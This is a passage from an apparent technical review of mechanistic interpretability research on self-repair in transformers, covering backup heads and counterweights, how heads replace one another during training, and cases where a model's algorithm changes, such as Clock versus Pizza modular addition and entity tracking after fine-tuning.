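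The neurons that compensated for the removed head varied with the prompt. In the Pythia-160m experiment, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect for more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also made small changes that largely cancelled out. Selecting the neurons with the strongest effect after each ablation makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, because it leaves out the neurons that changed in the opposite direction.

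Copy suppression is a form of erasure by attention heads. If we remove the components that predict "Mary", a copy-suppression head attends less to that name and suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing the name-movers and measuring how the direct effect of each later head changed. The two negative name-movers, (10,7) and (11,10), accounted for 39% of the compensation.

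Backup heads respond differently to the same ablation. When the name-movers that copy "Mary" are removed, the backup heads attend to her name more, and because they copy what they attend to, they raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name-movers' signal that directly predicts "Mary" before it reached the later heads. This made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond mainly to other information in the name-movers' output, which the researchers did not identify.

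### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out a full account of where repair comes from on the IOI task:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name were removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this and reduced copy suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

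The balance was different in Pythia. When the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits, Pythia-410m recovered about 0.55, so its logit difference ended slightly higher than before the ablation. Pythia-12b recovered only about 0.12. In the intact models, suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410m and by 0.2 in Pythia-12b, so Pythia-410m has more suppression to release.

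Gupta and colleagues then tested what would happen if the later heads could not change. They ablated heads that together contributed about 0.8 logits and held the main responding heads at their original outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
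| Pythia-1b | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12b | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

A negative loss means that the logit difference rose. In Pythia-410m, holding the backup heads fixed made only a small difference, but also holding the suppression heads fixed removed nearly all of the repair. In Pythia-12b, the backup heads still mattered, since holding them fixed raised the loss by 0.30 logits. Yet the total contribution of the remaining heads outside the suppression group grew by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads may compensate while others cancel their effect, but they have not tested this.

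The repaired share in Pythia-6.9b is only about a third, compared with about 70% at the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla model. The two figures do not conflict, because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of Chinchilla during factual recall, whereas Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads of Pythia on the IOI task. However, a percentage from one model and task is a poor guide to another.

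### The iterative inference hypothesis

Self-repair may be a by-product of how a model normally works, which would explain why the model has this ability even though nobody ablates its heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss one way this could happen, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a draft answer held in the residual stream. On this view, several heads in different layers can do the same task, such as copying a name. The first head to do it also writes a signal that the task is done, so later heads contribute less. If we ablate the first head, the signal that the task still needs doing remains, and a later head does it.

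Several observations fit this view:

- **Backup heads copy names in ordinary text.** They can do so even when no one has ablated the name-movers.
- **Backup heads can use the same input as name-movers.** When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names.
- **Some heads respond to their own output.** Rushing and Nanda added the output of head (21,1) in GPT-2 medium to its own input. The head then contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount they added.

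The second experiment is weaker than it looks, because giving later heads an earlier version of the residual stream is equivalent to zero-ablating everything in between. That disruption may have caused the backup heads to start copying.

Other evidence counts against this hypothesis. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output, whereas a signal that the job is done should make them contribute less. Rushing and Nanda also report, though only anecdotally, that models do not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads. The IOI circuit depends on several heads acting in sequence, and a later name-mover could not easily do the work of the S-inhibition heads. The hypothesis therefore seems more plausible for the last step of the IOI algorithm than for the first two.

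Gupta and colleagues applied the unembedding after each layer to see how the prediction developed, and found a pattern that may further limit this compensation. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value and then fell, as if later layers were correcting an overshoot. In Pythia-6.9b and Pythia-12b, the preference was highest at the output. If suppression exists to correct an overshoot, larger models may need less of it.

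### Opposition that was already there

An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without the head, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the head is removed or adjusts gradually to the strength of the head's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal in steps. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

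The strength of the core's signal is the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict, and found that the contribution was roughly

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

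where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to it. They call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

Take a counterweight with own = −0.1 and $\gamma$ = −0.4, and compare it with an imaginary switch that does not react until the signal is gone:

| Dose | Counterweight | Switch |
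|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An ablation that removes the signal exactly would raise both contributions by 0.4, so only the intermediate dose distinguishes them. At a dose of −1, the counterweight would contribute +0.3 and appear to have changed roles, even though it still responded to the core in the same way.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, most of them single MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for others.

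The count of 68 comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, which does not show that the response is a straight line. To check its shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. A curve through the same three points predicted the new results with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response is smooth but measurably curved. It levels off beyond a dose of −1.

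These results are also averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average could still change gradually. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a switching point shared by all pairs than against abrupt switching itself.

Ablations can deliver quite different doses from one prompt to the next. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the activation on the paired statement minus the normal one, setting a core neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of

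$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far more than is needed to reverse the signal, and a dose of +4 on the false statement, which exaggerates the normal signal. Differences like this could account for some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

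Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, with the name-movers (9,6) and (9,9) as the core. Ten of the heads they examined come later and can respond:

| Head | Role | $\gamma$ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,7) | Negative name-mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| (11,2) | Backup name-mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| (10,2) | Backup name-mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| (11,6) | Backup name-mover | −0.058 | Yes |
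| (10,0) | Name-mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| (11,10) | Negative name-mover | −0.035 | No |
| (11,9) | Backup name-mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| (10,10) | Backup name-mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| (10,6) | Backup name-mover | −0.012 | No |
| (10,1) | Backup name-mover | −0.004 | No |

Ahmad and colleagues label (11,6) a backup name-mover, although it is not one of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified. All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head (11,10) had a curved response because it receives much of the core's signal through (10,7). When the researchers controlled (10,7) as well, the response of (11,10) became nearly straight.

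Head (10,7) responds by far the most strongly, which fits the copy-suppression explanation. The evidence for the backup heads is weaker. Of the three later backup heads that behave most like name-movers, (10,1), (10,6) and (10,10), two showed no reliable response and the third showed only a weak one.

"Opposition" can also misdescribe what backup heads do. A head with own = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = −0.3 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the name-movers' signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight even though it never works against the answer. Gong and colleagues would call this head a dormant backup, and they prove that measurements of such a head in the intact model can be identical to those of an irrelevant one. The two accounts are therefore compatible for this head, and would differ only if its contribution stayed at zero until the signal had almost disappeared.

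Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain their results. In three of the models, they examined one strongly responding later neuron per model and found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. Rushing and Nanda's 30% measures something different, the effect of rescaling on the whole logit relative to the direct effect of the ablated head. If rescaling enlarges everything by 2%, a logit of 10 gains 0.2, which is 40% of a lost direct effect of 0.5. The same rescaling changes a neuron's contribution by only 0.01, from −0.5 to −0.51, which lowers the logit slightly instead of repairing it.

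Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention from ablation. They replaced one activation with another, which sometimes increased the norm of the residual stream, whereas ablating a head usually reduces it. They say their check does not extend to ablations. Even if counterweights explain most of the change in later components, rescaling can still be a separate cause of self-repair when a researcher removes a head.

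## Why heads can be replaced during training without loss of performance

Self-repair doesn't change the weights, so it cannot by itself explain how one head replaces another during training, when the weights do change and the intact model starts to work differently. Tigges and colleagues left the exact "load-balancing" mechanism behind the stable performance to future work.

Suppose head A adds 1.5 to the logit difference and head B adds 0.5. When we ablate A, B's contribution rises to 1.1, which makes up for 0.6 of the 1.5 removed. This is compensation, and it lasts only until we restore A, when B goes back to adding 0.5. Now suppose that at a later checkpoint, with nothing ablated, A adds 0.5 and B adds 1.5. B has then replaced A for 1.0 of the 1.5 that A used to add.

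Performance can also persist when no new head replaces an old one. Tigges and colleagues suggest that successor behaviour may have declined in the Pythia models because fewer heads showed it, while the remaining heads had a larger effect on the logits.

### A model with two heads

A hypothetical model shows how heads could be replaced without any self-repair. Two heads contribute $a$ and $b$ to the logit difference, and the training loss depends only on $a + b$ and is lowest when $a + b = 2$.

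| Arrangement | $a$ | $b$ | Drop if we delete the first head | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Even split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Roles reversed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heads opposed | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

All four arrangements have the same loss, so training could go from the first to the third without raising the loss, provided the sum stays at 2 on the way. Yet deleting the first head in the first arrangement would lower the logit difference by 1.5. An ablation measures how much the current model depends on a head, not how hard it would be for training to shift that head's contribution to other heads.

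Plain gradient descent would not make this move. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, each step is

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta L'(a+b), \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta L'(a+b)$$

Both contributions change by the same amount, so $a - b$ stays constant. Something else has to treat the two heads differently.

Noise is one possible cause of the replacement. Each training step uses a small batch of text, and real heads respond differently to different text, so the difference between two heads can drift. If it changes by about 0.01 per step in a random direction, it will typically take around 40,000 steps to drift by 2, which is enough to reverse their roles. For comparison, the Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps. Noise that affected both heads equally would not change the difference between them.

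Another possible cause is that the first head is slightly more useful for a different task. Suppose this raises the loss by $k$ for each unit the head contributes to the current task. Then the difference between the two heads' contributions, $a - b$, falls by $\eta k$ at every step, and the second head steadily takes over.

Weight decay, which shrinks large weights during training, is a third possibility, but its effect depends on how weights produce a contribution. If $a$ and $b$ are themselves weights, a squared penalty gives

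$$a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a+b)^2 + (a-b)^2\right]$$

For a fixed sum, the penalty is smallest when the two values are equal, so it would move the heads from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) and hold them there. This could explain why heads come to share work, but not why one replaces another.

In a real head, however, the contribution depends on several matrices multiplied together. If $a = uv$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$, the smallest penalty for a given contribution is $|a|$. For two such heads it is $|a| + |b|$, which equals 2 for any split in which neither contribution is negative. The penalty from weight decay is then the same whether the heads share the work or one head does it all. The penalty is higher for the last arrangement in the table, so a head that opposes the right answer would have to be useful enough on other text to offset the extra penalty.

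Multiplying weights also changes how the contributions grow under gradient descent. If $u$ and $v$ are equal in size for each head, the contributions grow in proportion to their current size instead of by equal amounts. For example, if the best sum rose from 2 to 4, the heads' contributions would go from (1.5, 0.5) to (3, 1), and the gap between them would grow from 1 to 2.

### Two heads that can exchange their contents

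Real transformers have something like the free movement in this model. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider two heads in the same layer that attend to the same positions on all the training data. Only the sum of their outputs affects the rest of the model, so part of one head's value matrix can move to the other head while changes to the output matrices cancel the effect. For two heads with 64 dimensions each, as in Pythia-160m, this allows 2 × 64², or 8,192, independent weight changes that don't affect the output, in addition to those possible within each head alone.

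A gradual rotation shows how far such changes can go. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the value matrices of the two heads, and mix them by an angle $\theta$:

$$V_1' = \cos\theta\, V_1 + \sin\theta\, V_2, \qquad V_2' = -\sin\theta\, V_1 + \cos\theta\, V_2$$

If we mix the output matrices $O_1$ and $O_2$ in the same way, the cross terms cancel and

$$O_1'V_1' + O_2'V_2' = O_1V_1 + O_2V_2$$

at every angle. At 90 degrees the two heads have exchanged their contents completely, and the model has given the same output throughout. The total squared size of the weights has not changed either, so weight decay would not resist the exchange.

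Two heads are unlikely to attend in exactly the same way, but if their attention patterns are close, one can take over the other's role with little loss of performance. This works only for heads in the same layer, so it can't explain the apparent exchange between the successor heads of Pythia-160m, which are six layers apart. Even if there is a path through the space of weights that preserves performance, training won't necessarily follow it.

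Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that two networks can have the same average loss and still compute different functions. They therefore propose measuring the average squared distance between the networks' outputs on the same inputs. The same check would be useful for replaced heads. After a replacement, a model might keep its average logit difference on the IOI task but get different sentences wrong, which would mean the new head is not an exact substitute for the old one.

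### Spare heads from an early stage

A head is easier to replace if another head can already do part of its job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found such redundancy in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of those characters, which the model had to label. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to find the answer in the context.

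Several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads, even though the model was trained without dropout. The full model was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy to about 98%, and so did removing the other seven together. Removing any other single head made almost no difference.

The redundancy among the induction heads is mostly spare capacity rather than self-repair, because the heads were all in the last layer, where removing one could not change the output of the others.

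Singh and colleagues then trained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge and the strongest in the full model. But the head that ranked second in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone, so how fast a head learns alone does not reliably predict its rank in the full model.

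Each of the three previous-token heads in the first layer could, on its own, support at least one of the strongest induction heads. In a model wired like this, a new induction head could use signals that earlier heads already provide.

Language models can also develop several heads that do related work at about the same time. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14m, the attention of heads (3,1) and (3,2) to the adjective rose roughly in step with performance across 154 checkpoints. Ablating the heads they had identified made the model worse at the task. But these heads were sensitive to the adjective's position and to whether the clue was an adjective, so they may be doing something simpler than telling senses apart.

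Redundant heads can be harmful. *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a 2026 theoretical study, derives the exact training dynamics of a single attention layer. In this layer, heads specialise in stages, and redundant ones add lasting variance to the output unless the attention normalisation suppresses them. In a related model of learning from context, however, redundant parts become harmless. Training may therefore preserve spare heads in some settings and discourage them in others.

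Redundancy might also grow with training, but researchers use the word for different things. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that redundancy rose from 0.52 to 0.72 between steps 10,000 and 300,000 of a GPT-2 training run. It defines redundancy as the extent to which an attention layer retrieves information that the residual stream already contains. A layer could score highly on this measure even if none of its heads could take over from another.

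*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the results of ablation and training can differ. It replaces the attention of selected heads with fixed patterns and then continues training. A small immediate rise in loss from replacing one head did not necessarily predict the final loss after replacing many heads and training further. This comparison changes both the number of heads replaced and the amount of training, so it does not isolate the effect of training. The set of heads suitable for fixed patterns was also fairly stable within a run. Of the 36 heads chosen a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 were chosen again at the halfway point, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

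### Weight decay and stability between runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how weight decay affects heads by training GPT-style models from different random starting weights. They trained 26 configurations with up to 12 layers, running most 50 times and the largest five times. Half of the smaller configurations used Adam, a standard optimiser, and their counterparts used AdamW, which adds weight decay in a separate step.

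A head's stability is the similarity between its attention pattern and the closest match in the same layer of another training run, averaged over all the other runs. AdamW clearly raised stability in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without MLP layers, but only slightly in shallow models with MLP layers. It hardly changed the models' ability to predict text.

Bali and colleagues suspect that weight growth during training makes heads less stable. Layers with larger query weights had less stable heads, and AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs. In one eight-layer model trained with Adam, stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.7 in the fifth. The residual stream was more similar between runs than the attention heads were, which fits the idea that different heads can together produce much the same result.

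In the two-head model, a squared penalty on the contributions would have a similar effect. Every run would end at an even split instead of keeping the difference it started with. The comparison is loose because Bali and colleagues measured attention patterns, not contributions, and attention depends on a product of query and key weights.

Their result also provides little evidence about replacement within a run. The stability score ignores which label a head has, so two runs would still score 1 if the only difference between them was that two heads had swapped patterns. A model could likewise exchange heads throughout training and end up with the same set of patterns. To find out whether weight decay reduces turnover, researchers could train one model several times with the same starting weights and data order, changing only the weight decay, and count how often heads lose their roles.

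### What self-repair could contribute

Self-repair could reduce the performance lost as an old head fades. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later components oppose a signal in rough proportion to its strength, so they should respond to gradual weakening as well as to ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference and later components subtract 0.4. If training weakens the head by 10%, its direct contribution falls by 0.1 and the opposition by 0.04, so the logit difference falls by only 0.06.

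The same opposition from later components weakens the training signal that would restore the head. In this example, the signal is 60% as strong as it would be if those components didn't respond. If they cancelled any change completely, this task would produce no training signal to preserve the head.

But self-repair also reduces the pressure on other heads to learn the role, because the less performance falls when the old head weakens, the less a replacement can improve it. Self-repair can protect performance for a while, but only changes to the weights can transfer the role to another head in the intact model.

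The opposition seems to arise during pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, but they found the same response in the base versions. They also found that a component tends to respond more strongly if the weights through which it reads the residual stream align with what the original neuron writes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Researchers could calculate this alignment at every checkpoint without running the model. However, the alignment predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the response, so it is not a specific measure of self-repair.

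In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) tracked self-repair in small transformers during training. They trained the models on artificial sequences in which one hidden variable influenced the whole sequence and others influenced individual segments, so several parts of a sequence gave evidence about the shared variable. When the researchers ablated single heads, later layers compensated. Models trained on similar data without the shared variable showed almost no compensation at any stage of training.

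The researchers then looked at checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The compensation was in the deeper layers very early in training and concentrated in the middle layers by the end, so the components that compensate also change during training. But here the researchers ablated whole layers and measured only the next layer's response, so they can't tell from this which heads compensated or whether any of them later took over.

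Rohweder and colleagues also present a theorem that removing one of two redundant units leaves the expected score of the right token at least as high as before. The stated conditions do not seem sufficient. A model that adds the two units' contributions satisfies the condition on curvature, but its score falls when it loses a helpful unit. Measurements of single heads also show that when one is removed, the rest of the model usually makes up for only part of the loss.

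### Tests that could separate the explanations

The new head's layer is one test of whether self-repair prepared the replacement. Only later components can repair a loss, so a replacement prepared by self-repair should be in a later layer, whereas ordinary weight updates could also produce one in the same layer or an earlier one. In Pythia-160m, the successor role apparently moved from head (5,9) to a head in a later layer, but 72 of the other 143 heads are in later layers, so this would happen by chance about half the time. If ten out of ten replacements were in later layers, the evidence would be much stronger, since the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a thousand. A fair baseline would include only heads that receive the information the role requires.

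*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes three heads that mattered at different times, all in the same layer. If one did take over from another, self-repair between the two was therefore not the reason.

Xu found that induction heads changed during training in all three models he studied. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of these heads, but their definition of self-repair leaves out indirect effects. If careful measurements that included indirect effects confirmed that impression, replacement would not generally depend on self-repair.

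A third test would be to check whether backup strength predicts which head $B$ takes over from an established head $A$. Gong and colleagues provide a suitable measure, the increase in the effect of ablating $B$ once $A$ is gone. The measure doesn't require a list of right answers, so researchers could also use it on ordinary text. In 11 of 12 further cases, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair.

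Researchers would calculate this score before $A$ began to weaken, rank the other heads, and check whether the one that took over had been near the top. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of training should make this kind of forecast instead of only describing finished models. A correct forecast would not establish self-repair, however, since $B$ might take over just because it could already copy names. The ranking would have to predict takeovers better than the heads' copy scores did at the same checkpoint.

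To distinguish random drift from a competing use for the old head, researchers could start several training runs from one checkpoint, each with the data in a different order. If the same head faded at about the same time in every run, a steady pressure, such as a competing use, would be the more likely cause. If different heads faded, or none did in some runs, drift would be more plausible. How suddenly a head changes is less informative, because a score with a cut-off, such as the copy score, can fall abruptly even if the head's weights change slowly.

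The most direct test would be to intervene during training. Singh and colleagues built software that can hold a head's output at a chosen value while the rest of the model continues to learn. With it, researchers could switch off an established name-mover at one checkpoint and immediately measure performance, which would include the effect of any self-repair. They could then resume training with the head still off. If performance improved more than in an untouched run, the extra improvement would come from changes to the weights. The researchers could also see which heads took over the name-mover's function and whether those same heads had compensated immediately after it was switched off.

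Researchers could also move weights between checkpoints to test what happened after one head took over from another. *Copying Before Suppression* transplants the parameters of a single suppressing head and compares the effect with transplanting eight random heads. For a name-mover, they could remove the new head from the later model and restore the old head's earlier weights. If performance returned, the rest of the network could still use the old head. If it didn't, other parts of the network would probably have changed along with the replacement.

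## Cases in which the algorithm changes

In the Pythia models, the steps of the IOI algorithm seem to have stayed the same while the heads changed. This finding covers one task, and training can also change how a network solves a problem. Steady performance doesn't rule out such a change, because two different methods can give the same answers.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two procedures that both reach perfect accuracy.

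Each procedure starts by placing the numbers on a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$. Here $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number that the network settles on during training. The Clock procedure adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza procedure finds the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it falls in, which requires only sums and absolute values. The logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

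$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The correct answer normally gets the highest logit in both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, but the Pizza logit also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock logit for the correct answer is 1 in both cases, while the Pizza logit is 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every candidate answer gets a Pizza logit of 0. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$. One Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

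Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They measured how much the right answer's logit typically varied among pairs the same distance apart, then divided that by how much it varied over all pairs. A low value means distance explains much of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for a network with attention fixed to be uniform and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks moved from Pizza to Clock, although all the networks compared had perfect accuracy.

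Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyses the neurons that form each representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concludes that Clock and Pizza networks implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared procedure. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a group of neurons favours answers spaced about 4 apart. Other groups favour answers at other spacings, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. Clock networks combine groups in the same way. The two kinds of network still produce different patterns of logits, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

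These comparisons are between separately trained networks, but a change within one run is better evidence that training can replace a method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues divided training on modular addition into three phases, memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A network that has memorised its training sums can keep getting them right while a general method forms, so researchers need to test it on sums it has not seen to detect the change.

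### The same heads in a different strategy

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) kept the labels fixed throughout training, so its model could also learn which label belonged to each of 12,800 kinds of handwritten character. As before, the model had two layers and no MLPs, and each input had two labelled images and a third to label.

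The model used two strategies in turn:

- **In-context learning.** Find the earlier image that matches the new one and copy the label next to it.
- **Context-constrained in-weights learning.** Use what the weights have stored about the new image's label, find that label in the context and copy it. The matching image is unnecessary, but the label has to be there.

Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary training sequences, so Singh and colleagues told them apart by swapping the labels in test sequences. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had label 25, but a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the model then sees another X, it answers 25 if it follows the context and 24 if it uses its stored associations. The model mostly followed the context early in training and its stored associations later. The two strategies coexisted between about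 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The second-layer heads kept doing much the same thing, matching the new image to a label's position and copying the label. The first-layer heads changed what they wrote at that position. Early on, they attended from each label to the image before it, so the second layer could match the new image to the earlier one. Later, they attended from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first-layer heads then turned each label into a typical image of its character, which the second layer could match to the new image in the same way, but the researchers could not verify this directly.

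The main evidence comes from combining weights from different checkpoints:

1. They gave every checkpoint the second layer and unembedding from the end of training. After the initial flat period, the hybrid models behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the switch between strategies. Changes in the second layer were therefore not needed for the switch.
2. They froze the embedding and first layer at a chosen checkpoint and took the remaining weights from later ones. The behaviour stayed almost as it was at that checkpoint.

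They also tested what the second strategy depended on at the end of training, using sequences that contained the right label but no matching image. Accuracy was 98.7%, against a chance level of 50%. It fell to 57.5% when they removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values, but was still 95.4% when they removed its contribution to the queries. The second layer therefore relied much more on what the first layer wrote at the context positions than on what it wrote at the new image.

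An induction score could easily be misleading about this change, because a change in a head's inputs can change its measured role. On the swapped sequences, the second-layer heads first attended more to the label that the context supported and later to the other one. They stopped being induction heads by the measure of attention alone, even though their later weights could support the earlier behaviour.

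To explain why the model switches, Singh and colleagues use a small mathematical model. In a version with single numbers instead of vectors, where every correct value is 1, the loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big](1-dbc)^2 + \alpha(ad)^2$$

The first strategy needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the second needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared parts $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer. The last term penalizes using $a$ and $d$ together. With $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 when only the first strategy is in place and 0 when only the second is. In the full version, $a$ has 20 dimensions and $d$ has 160, so the first strategy forms sooner, but the second eventually replaces it. If $\mu = 0$, the first strategy also reaches a loss of 0, so switching has no advantage.

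Singh and colleagues prevented the switch away from in-context learning by making the two images of a character identical. The images normally differed, which made matching them harder than recognising a fixed label. The same change worked in a 12-layer model with MLPs, where in-context learning otherwise partly faded during the run. The training data can therefore affect whether the algorithm persists, even when the architecture stays the same.

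### Entity tracking after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of data, can leave a model's method unchanged. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Each model read which objects were in seven boxes, then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, leaving all the MLP layers in place. They then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models, mean-ablating all the other heads.

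| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without this restriction | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had almost no accuracy. Llama's circuit also worked better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama, so the heads these models shared with Llama had improved or received better input.

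The circuit finds an object by its position in the list. Suppose the original prompt lists a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, and ends with a question about box X. Another prompt lists different objects in boxes A, B and C and ends with a question about box C. When Prakash and colleagues transferred the output of certain heads from the second prompt to the first, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the original list. The heads had carried the position "third", not the name of the box or the object.

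These heads worked the same way in all four models. One group detected the position, another passed it to the last word, and a third used it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of the fetching heads from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B on the same prompt. This alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model, so the original model could already use the improved signal.

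The circuit's heads changed more than its function did. A separate search in Goat-7B found 175 heads, which Prakash and colleagues describe as roughly a superset of Llama's 72. Three-quarters of Llama's heads (54 of 72) were in the same group in Goat-7B's circuit. If only these count as shared, the Jaccard similarity is 54/193, or 0.28, which is low mostly because of the heads added in Goat-7B.

Some heads also appear to have changed groups. Of the 13 fetching heads missing from that group in Goat-7B, five are in the published list of heads that pass on position. But four of those five are still fetching heads in FLoat-7B, which learned from the same arithmetic data. The apparent change of role could come from the fine-tuning method or from the search, and one search per model isn't enough to tell which.

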